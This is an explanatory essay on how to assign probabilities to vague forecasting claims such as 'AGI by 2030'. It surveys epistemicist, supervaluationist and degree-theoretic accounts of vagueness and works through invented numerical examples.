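# Assigning probabilities to vague claims such as "AGI by 2030" or "AI causes catastrophe"

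## Vague claims, borderline cases and degrees of belief

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often assign probabilities to claims whose main words have no fixed boundary, such as "AGI by 2030" and "AI causes catastrophe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but people have not agreed how much work counts as "most". They also have not agreed how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Philosophers have puzzled over vague words since antiquity, usually with everyday examples such as "bald" and "heap". In recent decades, some have also asked what it means to be 30% confident of a claim that contains a vague word.

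The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of a friend who says "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". Suppose that in 100 years our descendants are alive, but genetic engineering has made them a different species. Or suppose that people live on only as uploads (computer simulations of human minds), or that everyone is frozen and waiting to be revived. The friend never thought about whether these futures count as extinction. If asked, the friend might have had an immediate answer for some of them and no answer for others, and some answers would have depended on how the question was worded. So nothing the friend had in mind settles whether humanity would be extinct if only uploaded or genetically altered descendants survived.

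Charles Sanders Peirce described this situation in a 1902 dictionary entry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reprints. He called a proposition vague when, for some possible states of things, it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker would have regarded them as allowed or excluded had he considered them. He attributed this uncertainty to the speaker's indeterminate habits of language, not to any ignorance in the listener.

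Now let the friend add a number, say 10%. To see why the number is a problem, one needs the ordinary theory of such numbers. A proposition is what a sentence claims about the world. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1, so the friend has a credence of 0.1. On the ordinary theory, a reasonable person's credences obey the axioms of probability. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, state them for sentences, with P(A) for the probability of A:

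- P(A) is a number from 0 to 1, and logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- A logical truth has probability 1 and a contradiction has probability 0.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, because A and not-A cannot both be true and "A or not-A" is a logical truth.

An equivalent approach uses sets. Each possibility gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An event is a set of possibilities, and its probability is the total weight of its members. Vague claims are a problem for this approach because each possibility must be either in the set or out of it. For example, suppose the world in 100 years has four possible states, with invented weights: nobody is left (0.05), only uploads are left (0.10), only genetically altered descendants are left (0.15), or people much like us are still around (0.70). If only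 the first state counts as human extinction, the probability of extinction is 0.05. Including the uploads as well makes it 0.15, including the altered descendants instead makes it 0.20, and including both makes it 0.30. All four answers obey the axioms, so even someone who settled on exactly these weights would have no single probability of extinction to report.

Hájek and his co-authors explicitly assume that probability deals with propositions that are either true or false. The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), similarly concedes that the model in which a person has one exact credence for every sentence is a crude idealisation, which makes sense for someone who sees no possible vagueness in their own sentences. People disagree about how serious a problem this is. Ngo thinks we need something other than true-or-false propositions,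 while John Wentworth, another AI researcher, thinks ordinary probability can treat the speaker's meaning as one more unknown.

### Borderline cases

A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary that anyone can identify. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but our concept of baldness doesn't specify an exact number of hairs, and some people fall in between. "Bald" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to these borderline cases, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts.

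A case is borderline in the full sense, the one that matters for vagueness, when doubt would remain after every possible method of settling the question had been tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and then consult a chart of weight for height, and each step may remove some of the doubt. If a better method could settle the question, the boy is a borderline case only relative to the methods she has tried.

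A claim is indeterminate when the facts and the meaning of its words do not settle whether it is true. Indeterminate claims usually come from borderline cases, but they can also arise because nobody has yet drawn a relevant distinction. Field's example is people before Newton, who used "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight. Suppose that a rock on the moon has more mass than a rock on Earth, but weighs less. Little in those people's usage favours either answer to whether the moon rock is "heavier", because almost everything they compared was on the surface of the Earth, where objects with more mass also weigh more. The friend's use of "extinct" can be analysed in the same way.

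Philosophers write DA for "it is determinate that A" and call D the determinately operator. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and A is the claim "Herbert is bald", then neither DA nor D(not-A) holds. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, defines "it is indefinite that A" in this way. He also notes that it can be indefinite whether someone is a borderline case. In his example, James has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, and it may be unclear whether James is a borderline case or plainly bald. Philosophers call this blurring of the borderline region's boundary higher-order vagueness.

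A precisification of a vague word is one admissible way of drawing a sharp line for it, consistent with all its clear cases. For illustration, "fewer than 20,000 hairs" and "fewer than 30,000 hairs" might both be precisifications of "bald", but a line that counted Picasso as not bald would not be. Explaining D in these terms, so that a claim is determinate when it is true on every precisification, is circular, because one has to know which cases are clear before one can say which lines are admissible, and the clear cases are those where D holds. Field accepts that this is circular but does not think it fatal, since nobody can define "not" in simpler terms either and we understand "not" perfectly well.

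Borderline claims can also be logically tied to each other, which Fine calls penumbral connection. Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indeterminate, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because any line drawn between the colours puts the blob on only one side. "The blob is pink and small" stays indeterminate because its two parts are not tied in this way. Claims about AGI can have such ties too. If the weaker of two borderline systems counts as AGI, so does the stronger one, though it may be unsettled whether either counts.

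Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. A man with no hairs on his head is bald. If a man is bald, he is still bald with one more hair. Applying the second premise a million times leads to the conclusion that a man with a million hairs is bald. That is false, so a premise or a step in the reasoning must be wrong. But in ordinary logic, anyone who rejects the second premise must accept that at some point a single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald.

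### What vagueness is not

Several other defects of a claim look like vagueness but need different remedies. Fine separates some of them with an invented word for numbers, "nice". Suppose that a number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. No rule covers 13, 14 or 15, so "nice" is vague. If "nice" instead has two separate definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", it is ambiguous, and 15 is nice in one sense but not the other. If its only definition is "greater than 15", it is merely general, because it covers many numbers but leaves no doubt about which. Even with that definition, it may be impossible to prove whether there are infinitely many nice twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), but that would not be a defect in the word "nice".

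A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying what they meant. Someone who says "child" can explain that they meant a young person and not a son or daughter of any age. But they cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it, because that would be a new, sharper use of the word. "By 2030" is mildly ambiguous, since it could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and a forecaster can easily say which. "AGI" is harder to clarify because it is vague, as "child" is.

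Lacking detail is different from being vague. "AI will cause a disaster" gives no date or place. If it means "at some time, somewhere", it is very general, and it is more probable than the same claim with a date because it covers more possibilities. Adding a year and a country makes the claim more specific, but "disaster" still has borderline cases.

The probability can also be vague, rather than the claim. If a forecaster says that a named company will "probably" release a named product before 1 January, the claim about the product is reasonably sharp, but "probably" is vague. Hájek and his co-authors compare probability to temperature, since both are quantities that people can describe loosely ("high") or with a number. Asking for a number removes this kind of vagueness. It does not help with "AGI by 2030", where the forecaster has already given a number and the claim is still vague.

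A vague claim is also different from an imprecise credence, which is a range such as 0.1 to 0.3 instead of a single number, often because the evidence is thin. Someone can have an imprecise credence in a claim that isn't vague.

### Where the different rules for credence come from

A passenger who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" can no longer be sure that it is seaworthy. Should the passenger's credence fall to a half, fall to zero, or have no particular value? *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, by Santorio and Williams, lists the explicit attempts to answer this question, from Field (2000) to Bacon (2018). The answers differ largely because they start from different theories of vagueness. Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018) names three of the most popular theories.

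Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. For example, some exact number of hairs divides the bald from everyone else. On this view, a vague claim is either true or false in every possibility, so a credence in it is an ordinary probability that includes some doubt about where the boundary lies.

Supervaluationists hold that a vague claim is true if it is true on every precisification (way of making it precise), false if it is false on every one, and neither if they disagree. For possibilities where precisifications disagree, one can either withhold the probability from both the claim and its negation or keep a separate credence in the claim under each precisification.

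Degree theorists assign a borderline claim a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so "Herbert is bald" might be true to degree 0.5. The natural rule is then that a borderline possibility adds to one's credence in a claim in proportion to how true the claim would be if that possibility were actual.

Degrees of truth and credences are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. When a fair coin has been tossed and covered, "The coin shows heads" is wholly true or wholly false, and a credence of 0.5 measures the doubt of a person who has not looked. If that person has counted every hair on Herbert's head and "Herbert is bald" still has the value 0.5, that value cannot be measuring ignorance of his hair. Hájek and his co-authors add a formal difference. Many degree theorists calculate the degree of truth of "A and B" from those of A and B alone, but probabilities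 cannot generally be calculated this way. On one toss of a fair coin, "heads and heads" has probability 0.5 and "heads and tails" has probability 0, even though heads and tails each have probability 0.5.

### The three-scenario example

A forecast of AGI usually mixes the two things that the coin and Herbert keep apart. The forecaster does not know what the systems of 2030 will be able to do, and even full knowledge of that might not settle whether they are AGI. Consider a forecaster who divides the future into three scenarios:

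| The systems of 2030 | Credence | How far they count as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly AGI: they match people at practically all intellectual work | 0.2 | 1 |
| Borderline: they match people at much of it but not at some important parts, such as running a project for a year | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Clearly not AGI: they still fail at large parts of ordinary office work | 0.3 | 0 |

All these figures are invented. They allow readers to apply each account of credence to the same numbers and compare the results for "AGI by 2030".

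The three credences add up to 1, as the axioms require, because exactly one of the scenarios will happen. Using the operator D, and writing A for "there is AGI by 2030", the forecaster has a credence of 0.2 in DA, 0.3 in D(not-A) and 0.5 that neither is true. The example assumes that it is always clear whether a system is a borderline case. In practice this may be unclear, a problem known as higher-order vagueness.

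The 0.5 is the forecaster's credence that the borderline scenario will happen, and observation can move it close to 0 or 1 by 2030. The 0.6 measures how far the systems count as AGI if the scenario does happen, and further tests of the systems would not change it. A degree theorist can read the 0.6 as a degree of truth, an epistemicist as the probability that the hidden boundary of "AGI" is low enough to include these systems, and a supervaluationist as the share of precisifications on which they qualify.

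On every reading, the 0.2 counts towards "AGI by 2030" and the 0.3 counts against it. The readings differ on how to count the 0.5 in the middle.

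## Whether a borderline case is something we are ignorant of

Suppose that 2030 arrives and the borderline scenario of the three-scenario example has come true. The forecaster reads every test result and learns exactly which tasks the systems can do. Her credence in the borderline scenario is now 1, but she still hesitates to say whether the systems are AGI. Is she still uncertain about something? There is a simple argument that she is not:

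1. Uncertainty is about which possibility is actual.
2. Someone who knew every precise fact would know which possibility is actual, and so would have no uncertainty left.
3. That person could still find "this is AGI" a borderline claim.
4. So whatever attitude that person has towards "this is AGI", it is not uncertainty.

A precise fact here is one that people can state without vague words, for example that a system completed 612 of 1,000 listed tasks.

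Mathematics seems to offer counterexamples to the premise that uncertainty is about which possibility is actual. Someone can be unsure whether a large number is prime, although it is prime in every possibility or in none. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, gives an example that also involves vagueness. The number 17 may be a borderline case of a "small" number, but if it is small, it could not have failed to be small. One can repair the argument by supposing that the person who knows every precise fact is also a perfect reasoner. She would then know whether the large number is prime, but she seems no better placed than anyone else to say whether 17 is small.

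Epistemicists think she would still be uncertain, because there is a further fact about which side of the boundary of "AGI" the systems fall on. According to Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, a statement made in vague words is still either true or false, though nobody can find out which when the case is borderline. On this view, a forecaster who knew everything else about the systems would still not know whether they count as AGI. Adding the boundary to her knowledge does not rescue the argument, because the claim would then no longer be borderline for her. If she knew that AGI begins at 600 tasks and that the system did 612, she would answer yes.

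The argument assumes that there is no boundary for the forecaster to be ignorant of, so it can't refute epistemicism. But it does show how much epistemicists have to claim. On their view, the forecaster could take the systems apart, interview everyone who has ever used the word "AGI", and still not know where the boundary is.

In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, the philosopher Cian Dorr (2003) argues that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We also don't want to say whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy, but only because we don't know.

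Williamson has an argument on the other side, which Dorr (2005) simplifies in *Williamson on Epistemicism*. In it, someone shows a borderline heap to several omniscient, co-operative people and tells each of them to say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all follow the instruction, they must either all say "yes" or all stay silent. If someone then removes grains one at a time, they should all stop saying "yes" at the same grain, which looks very much like a sharp boundary. Dorr replies that with a borderline heap, it is indeterminate whether a person who says "yes" has followed the instruction, and the same is true of a person who stays silent. So there is no reason to expect omniscient people to agree. If we define co-operative people as those who do follow the instruction, they must agree, but it is indeterminate which people are co-operative. I think this reply works, at least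 for anyone who doesn't already believe in hidden boundaries.

### How one might tell the two attitudes apart

Dorr describes two cases in which a woman can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60% and 70% full, and someone who can't see it asks her a question. In one case the question is "Is it at least 65% full?" and in the other it is "Is it pretty full?" She doesn't want to say yes or no to either. Three features might distinguish her attitudes to the two questions.

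One difference between ordinary uncertainty and hesitation over a borderline case is whether further inquiry could help. A closer look at a glass would show whether it is at least 65% full, but would do little to settle whether it is "pretty full". Crispin Wright notes in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases* that ordinary partial belief usually comes with some idea of how one's evidence could be better, while hesitation over a borderline case does not.

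Another question is whether it makes sense to guess. Someone can guess that a glass is at least 65% full, and a measurement will show whether she was right. If she guesses that it is pretty full, it's hard to say what would make her right. Field thinks it is misguided even to speculate about a question that one takes to have no determinate answer.

The last sign is whether she feels ignorant or ambivalent. "I don't know" is the right reply to the question about 65%. It would be misleading as a reply to the question about "pretty full", because the other person would conclude that she can't see the glass well. A better reply would be "sort of" or "it's about two-thirds full".

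None of these marks settles the matter alone. Many questions could not be answered by any inquiry, yet nobody regards them as borderline. Whether guessing makes sense depends on whether there is a fact to guess at, and epistemicists and their opponents disagree about that. Wright also describes two people who don't feel ambivalent about borderline cases. Tim uses vague words as everyone else does, but he has become convinced of epistemicism and treats every borderline case as a hidden fact. Hugh is so opinionated that he is completely certain of every verdict he reaches, even if he said the opposite yesterday. It would be strange to say that Tim and Hugh don't understand the word "bald", so a competent speaker need not feel ambivalent about borderline cases, although most do.

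### Williamson's puzzle

Most people find epistemicism incredible when they first hear it. The main reason to take it seriously is an argument that Field calls Williamson's puzzle. Suppose Joe is a borderline case of a rich man, and we know so much about his income, assets and debts that learning more about them couldn't help us decide whether he is rich.

1. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, then it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich. If Joe is not rich, then it is a determinate fact that Joe is not rich.
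3. So there is a determinate fact about whether Joe is rich.

If we replace "Joe is rich" with "this system is AGI" in the argument, we can conclude that there is a fact about whether the system is AGI. The same substitution works for any question, so if the argument is sound, every question has a factual answer. Field points out that one could equally "prove" that there is an objective fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream, or about whether Bizet and Verdi would have been French or Italian if they had been compatriots.

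Williamson has a closely related argument about ignorance, which Dorr restates without mentioning truth. Either Williamson is thin or he isn't. We know neither that he is thin nor that he isn't. So either he is thin and we don't know it, or he isn't thin and we don't know that. Either way, we are ignorant of something.

One way to block the puzzle is to give up the law of excluded middle, the rule of classical logic that every instance of "A or not-A" is true. Wright's *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) does this cautiously, modeling the logic of vague words on intuitionism in mathematics. On this view, one need not hold that a borderline claim is either true or false, but one doesn't say that it is neither. Field sees several drawbacks to giving up excluded middle. One would have to choose among many rival logics that lack it. Since almost any sentence might turn out to be vague,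 one might also have to stop relying on excluded middle nearly everywhere.

Field prefers to keep excluded middle and reject the second step. On his view, "it is determinate that Joe is rich" is a stronger claim than "Joe is rich", so in a borderline case one can't move from the weaker claim to the stronger. This makes it awkward to explain why it is misguided to wonder whether Joe is rich, given that he either is or is not. Field's explanation is a theory of credence in which a person's credences in a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1.

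### The dispute over epistemicism

Field also objects more directly that epistemicists blur the difference between questions we can't answer and questions that have no factual answer. Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that no measurement could show whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein thought there was not. Nearly everyone regards this as a real disagreement, and in 1987 the physicist John Bell tentatively proposed reviving Lorentz's theory to help interpret quantum mechanics. Similarly, if the universe is not deterministic, some details of the interior of a black hole may be impossible for anyone outside to discover or predict, but we still think there are facts about them. Field finds it "beyond belief" that whether Joe is rich is an undiscoverable fact of this kind.

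Some epistemicists have replied that learning about the inside of the black hole is only physically impossible, whereas learning whether Joe is rich is conceptually impossible. Field asks what exactly is supposed to be conceptually impossible. It can't simply be knowing whether Joe is rich, because we might discover that he has billions in Swiss bank accounts. If the claim is that we can't know whether he is rich given that he is a borderline case, everyone can agree, since nobody can know something that isn't determinately so. If the claim is that we can't know given his exact finances, epistemicists need to explain why no possible faculty could detect a fact that they say exists. Field thinks they would have to treat our inability as a sort of medical limitation, which he finds hopelessly unintuitive.

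The objection is strong, but the simultaneity example is less decisive than it looks. An epistemicist could say that Einstein denied that any relation of absolute simultaneity exists, so "these events are absolutely simultaneous" is false. Einstein and Lorentz would then still disagree, without any question lacking an answer. But this reply would not make it easier to believe that there is a hidden fact about whether Joe is rich.

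Williamson defends the view by explaining why we can't know where the boundaries are. He starts from the idea that you know something only if you were not close to being wrong. Usually, you are close to being wrong because the facts could easily have been different. If I guess that there are 40 people in a room and happen to be right, I don't know it, because there could easily have been 41. In borderline cases, the meaning of the word could easily have been different. Suppose that Jack is just bald enough to count as bald. If people had used the word "bald" very slightly differently, its meaning would have been slightly more demanding, and "Jack is bald" would have been false even with his scalp exactly the same. Speakers can't tell these two situations apart, so someone who says "Jack is bald" is right partly by luck and doesn't know that Jack is bald.

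The same goes for AGI. Suppose that the hidden boundary is at 600 tasks and a system does 612. Someone who calls it AGI is correct, but if people had used the term slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 620, and the same person would still have called it AGI and been wrong. Even complete information about the system wouldn't reduce this risk of error, because the risk comes from the word. So Williamson can distinguish Joe from the black hole, although he still thinks there is a fact in both cases. He can also deal with "17 is small", because the meaning of "small" could have been different even though the number could not. Williamson (1997) claims in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that the explanation also predicts higher-order vagueness.

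*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, a chapter by Wright, objects that the explanation is too limited because it doesn't plausibly account for our ignorance throughout the borderline area. In the invented example, if the boundary is at 600 tasks, a slight change in usage could affect whether a system that does 612 counts as AGI. But if the borderline area runs from 400 to 800, it's unclear why a slight change should prevent us from knowing that a system that does 450 is not AGI. Wright also thinks the explanation fails for deliberate approximations such as "roughly six feet tall".

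Another question is how our use of a word could pick out one exact boundary. Dorr considers a case where people's use of a word equally supports saying that it applies and saying that it doesn't. Williamson replies that falsehood is the default, so the word doesn't apply. But suppose people's use of the name "Kilimanjaro" is connected in the same way to two slightly different candidates for being the mountain. Neither candidate is the default, so it is hard to see what could make the name refer to one and not the other.

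### Cases where neither verdict is known to be wrong

Most philosophers who reject epistemicism still agree with Williamson that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. But Wright, who calls this claim Verdict Exclusion, argues that we should neither accept nor deny it.

Wright starts from how we treat each other's opinions. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, we don't conclude that someone who calls it red, or someone who calls it orange, has something wrong with their eyes or their English. If we knew that no such verdict could be knowledge, we would have to see these opinions as baseless, and Wright thinks a good theory of vagueness should not make our ordinary practice irrational. He also finds it hard to believe that a man could be bald although nobody could ever tell, even in the best possible conditions. If there can't be undetectable baldness or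 undetectable non-baldness, Verdict Exclusion leads to a contradiction. Herbert can't be bald, because then somebody could know it, which Verdict Exclusion rules out, and he can't be not bald for the same reason.

Stephen Schiffer, who traces vagueness to a special kind of partial belief, defends Verdict Exclusion with an example. You are holding a ball in perfect light and can see exactly what colour it is, but you can't justifiably say that it is red or that it isn't, and you can't imagine any discovery that would help. Schiffer says that surely nobody could know whether the ball is red. Wright accepts most of this description but rejects the conclusion. He thinks you have learned only that your evidence didn't move you to a verdict. If the same evidence had inclined you slightly towards "red", you would have thought that having no opinion gave the evidence too little weight, and you don't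 know that you would have been wrong.

Wright calls your state a quandary. You don't know whether the ball is red or of any way to find out, and you don't know that there is a way to find out, or even that it is possible to know. He deliberately does not add that you know that knowing is impossible. He first proposes that a claim is borderline when a fully competent person could be in a quandary about it, even if many competent people are not.

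This position is hard to keep stable. Suppose that Aye says the patch is red, Nay says it is not, and nobody knows that either of them lacks knowledge. If someone knew that the patch is not red, they could work out that Aye doesn't know it is red, which contradicts our supposition. So nobody knows that the patch is not red. By the same reasoning nobody knows that it is red, which is Verdict Exclusion again. Wright responds by distinguishing knowing something from being in a position to claim to know it. If I carefully count a large bag of marbles, I may well know how many there are, but if you press me I'll admit that I could have miscounted and stop claiming to know. Wright thinks that nobody is in a position to claim knowledge in a borderline case, which doesn't imply that nobody has it. He accepts that this distinction needs more explanation than he gives in that paper.

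If Wright is correct, the well-informed forecaster can't infer from her hesitation either that there is nothing left to know about whether the systems are AGI or, as Williamson holds, that she is missing a hidden fact.

### Vagueness without ignorance

Unlike Williamson, Dorr thinks that our reluctance to answer borderline questions has nothing to do with ignorance. He imagines a woman and a man who explore a jungle separately, looking for fruit trees, and who can make only two sounds. When she hoots, he expects a tree with a lot of fruit, and when she yelps, he expects one with less, but there is no particular number at which his expectations change sharply. Suppose he can see that she has found a tree, so she can also choose to say nothing. She counts exactly 65 fruit on it. She stays silent because a hoot would make him think there were more and a yelp would make him think there were fewer,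 even though there is nothing about the tree that she doesn't know. Dorr thinks we avoid saying that a two-thirds-full glass is or isn't pretty full for the same sort of reason.

But we would be just as reluctant to answer when nobody could be misled, as in an exam where the examiner could see the glass as well as we could. Dorr replies that a candidate wants to seem competent, and the examiner will judge her by whether she answers as she would if she were really trying to inform someone.

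A more serious problem comes from a principle that nearly everyone accepts, which Dorr calls Unknowability: if it is indeterminate whether something is so, no human being knows that it is so. Suppose the woman looking at the glass knows neither that it is pretty full nor that it isn't. If it were pretty full, she would be ignorant of a fact that would have given her a good reason to say yes, and it would be hard to deny that her ignorance was keeping her from answering. Dorr says ignorance isn't what is stopping her, so the glass can't be pretty full. The same reasoning shows that it can't fail to be pretty full, which contradicts the first conclusion.

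Dorr's solution is to give up Unknowability. It is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full, so it is also indeterminate whether the woman knows that it is. This blocks Williamson's argument that we are ignorant of something, because that argument relies on the premise that we definitely don't know either way. Dorr treats belief similarly. If asked whether he *thought* the glass was pretty full, he would be inclined to say "sort of". In *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* (2026), Keefe also argues that there are borderline cases of belief.

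Unlike Wright, Dorr accepts excluded middle. In his example, most of us are happy to say that every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvin is red or orange, and that Arcturus is such a star. It follows that Arcturus is red or orange, but if its colour is a borderline case, we become reluctant to say so. Dorr thinks the statement is true, and that we avoid it because it invites the question "Which?" and we wouldn't want to answer that. He then points out that anyone who keeps both excluded middle and Unknowability has to accept, for example, that everybody has some exact mass to the nearest gram, but that we can never know what it is "no matter how accurately we weigh them". Epistemicists accept this. Dorr thinks it is absurd, and that the way to avoid it is to drop Unknowability.

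Dorr's view also faces an objection, because many people will say that when they introspect they plainly find neither a belief that the glass is pretty full nor a belief that it isn't. Dorr admits that he has little to say in reply, except that they might be misdescribing what they find.

### What depends on the answer

If epistemicists are right, the forecaster was uncertain before 2030 about what the systems would be able to do and about where the boundary of "AGI" lies. On this view both are ordinary unknowns, so the 0.5 and the 0.6 in the three-scenario example are both probabilities, and ordinary probability theory is enough to combine them.

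If epistemicists are wrong, only the 0.5 is a credence, and the probability axioms don't tell her how to combine it with the 0.6.

Vagueness may not require any change to probability theory, though. Dorr notes that his two explorers could have standard credences about the number of fruit on each tree, even though their language is vague. The forecaster could likewise report 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three scenarios and decline to give a single probability for "AGI by 2030". But if she wants to give one number, as most published forecasts do, she needs a rule for how much the borderline scenario adds to it.

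## Treating the unsettled boundary as an unknown

The most conservative rule leaves probability theory unchanged. The forecaster doesn't know how capable the systems of 2030 will be or where the line for "AGI" lies, so she spreads her credence over the possibilities for both.

Suppose there is an agreed test that scores systems from 0 to 100. She thinks the best system of 2030 will score 60, 75 or 95, with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. She also thinks that a system needs either 70 or 80 points to be AGI, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. All these figures are invented. Her credence in A, the claim that there is AGI by 2030, is then

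P(A) = Σ P(s) × C(the line includes s),

where s stands for a scenario, C is her credence about the line, and the sum runs over all the scenarios. A score of 60 is below both lines and adds nothing. A score of 75 is enough only if the line is at 70, so it adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A score of 95 is enough either way and adds 0.2. The total is 0.5. The three-scenario example gives the same result if we read its 0.6 as a probability.

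The formula works because it divides the future more finely:

| Best score in 2030 | Line at 70 (0.6) | Line at 80 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (0.3) | 0.18, not AGI | 0.12, not AGI |
| 75 (0.5) | 0.30, AGI | 0.20, not AGI |
| 95 (0.2) | 0.12, AGI | 0.08, AGI |

A score of 75 by itself is neither in nor out of the set of AGI outcomes, but it is in the set if the line is at 70. The three AGI cells add up to 0.5, as do the other three, so her credences in A and not-A add up to 1.

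Someone who is sure that the line is at 80 and thinks a score of 95 is as likely as not would also assign 0.5, but would expect to be certain whether the claim is true once the test results are in. Our forecaster will still have a credence of 0.6 if the best system scores 75.

The multiplication also assumes that her credence about the line doesn't depend on the score. If it does, she has to use her credence about the line given that score. Suppose she thinks that systems will reach 75 only if the test is easier than it looks, which would make a low line less plausible. If her credence that the line is at 70, given a score of 75, is 0.4, then P(A) falls to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4.

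### Two systems, one line

Now suppose that two companies each have a system that scores 75. The forecaster's credence that each one is AGI is 0.6. Her credence that both are AGI is also 0.6, because the same line applies to both systems. If the line is at 70, both are AGI, and if it is at 80, neither is. If the two events were independent, her credence in both would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

With ten such systems, the mistake would be much larger. If they were independent, the chance that at least one was AGI would be 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.9999. But they share the same line, so the chance is still 0.6. Building more systems at the same level doesn't make it more likely that one of them is AGI, and if she learned that one was, she should be certain that all ten were.

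The shared line also preserves penumbral connections, the logical ties between borderline claims. No line includes a system that scores 74 and excludes one that scores 76, so "the weaker system is AGI and the stronger one isn't" gets a credence of 0. A forecaster who gave each system a separate line would have to treat that combination as possible.

If a forecaster thinks the boundary of "AGI" is unrelated to the boundary of "catastrophe", then under this theory her credence that a borderline system is AGI and a borderline event is a catastrophe should be the product of her credences in each. Stephen Schiffer disputes this result.

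Spreading credence over lines also helps to explain why the sorites paradox is so persuasive. *Adjectival vagueness in a bayesian model of interpretation* (Lassiter and Goodman, 2017) uses a model of this kind to implement an explanation by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Suppose the line is equally likely to be at any whole number from 61 to 80. The premise "if a system with 80 points is AGI, so is one with 79" is false only if the line is at exactly 80, so it should have a credence of 0.95. The same is true of all twenty premises down to "if a system with 61 points is AGI, so is one with 60". But the line is at one of these twenty numbers, so one of the premises must be false, and the credence that they are all true is 0. We find each premise nearly certain and overlook how the small doubts add up. Lassiter and Goodman count it as an advantage that this explanation needs no machinery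 designed specially for vagueness.

### A variable that nothing would reveal

For an epistemicist, the line is a hidden fact and the formula needs no further defence. John Wentworth thinks one can use the formula without believing in any such fact. Richard Ngo opened an exchange with him by arguing that claims should be given intermediate degrees of truth. One of Ngo's examples was the claim that a shop is 500 metres away, which is probably true as an approximation and false as an exact measurement. Wentworth replied that the useful question is how large an error the speaker allows, which is measured in metres, not degrees of truth. Ngo agreed that an error of one metre is clearly acceptable and an error of ten kilometres clearly isn't, but he saw no reason to think that anyone could deduce a correct cut-off between them, even from every fact about the speaker's brain.

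Wentworth treats the meaning of a vague claim as a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model includes but nobody observes directly. When Ngo's friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, a Bayesian listener (one who updates credences by the rules of probability) can treat the words, the rest of the conversation and anything the friend says about his intentions as evidence about what the sentence means. Wentworth points out that the mathematics allows the listener to remain uncertain about the meaning even after learning the complete physical state of the world. Another participant asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty, and Wentworth said that nothing would.

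He compares this to the temperature of an ideal gas. In the simplest statistical model, the particles' velocities follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance proportional to the temperature T. Someone who knows every velocity can use Bayes' rule to estimate T. The resulting probabilities peak sharply near the value that matches the particles' average energy, but the peak has some width. With ten particles, the uncertainty is roughly a quarter of T, and with a million it is less than a tenth of a percent of T. It never reaches zero, even though the particles are all there is to learn about in this model.

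The comparison shows that the probability axioms allow a credence to stay between 0 and 1 when there is nothing left to observe. It doesn't show that such a credence is about anything. Physicists use T because it predicts the velocities of particles they haven't measured yet, and a boundary for "AGI" might similarly help predict what people will call the next system. Once all the particles have been measured, or everyone who will ever use the word has spoken, the variable has nothing left to predict, and it's hard to say what would make a credence of 0.6 in one of its values better than a credence of 0.3.

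### The Earth as a sphere

Ngo later replied that vagueness and uncertainty are different, because only uncertainty follows the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth has a credence of between 0.8 and 0.9 that the Earth is a sphere, to allow for the vagueness of "sphere". By definition, every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre, so he should be at least 80% confident that this is true of the Earth. But the Earth has mountains, so the claim is plainly false.

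Ngo correctly assumes that if one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. But "sphere" and "equally far" can each be read strictly or loosely. The Earth's radius is about 21 kilometres longer at the equator than at the poles, a difference of about 0.3%. If "sphere" allows differences of 1%, the Earth is a sphere, but it follows only that the points on its surface are equally far from the centre to within 1%, which is true. If "sphere" allows no differences, the tautology holds exactly, but the Earth is certainly not a sphere and the credence should have been 0. On either reading, the two claims are both true or both false.

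One could insist that people use "sphere" loosely and "equally far" strictly. Then "if the Earth is a sphere, its surface points are equally far from its centre" is no longer a tautology. Under the probability axioms, someone with a credence of 0.85 that the Earth is a sphere and 0 that its surface points are equally far from its centre can have a credence of at most 0.15 in that conditional. So the example shows that three particular credences are inconsistent with one another, not that vagueness breaks the laws of probability.

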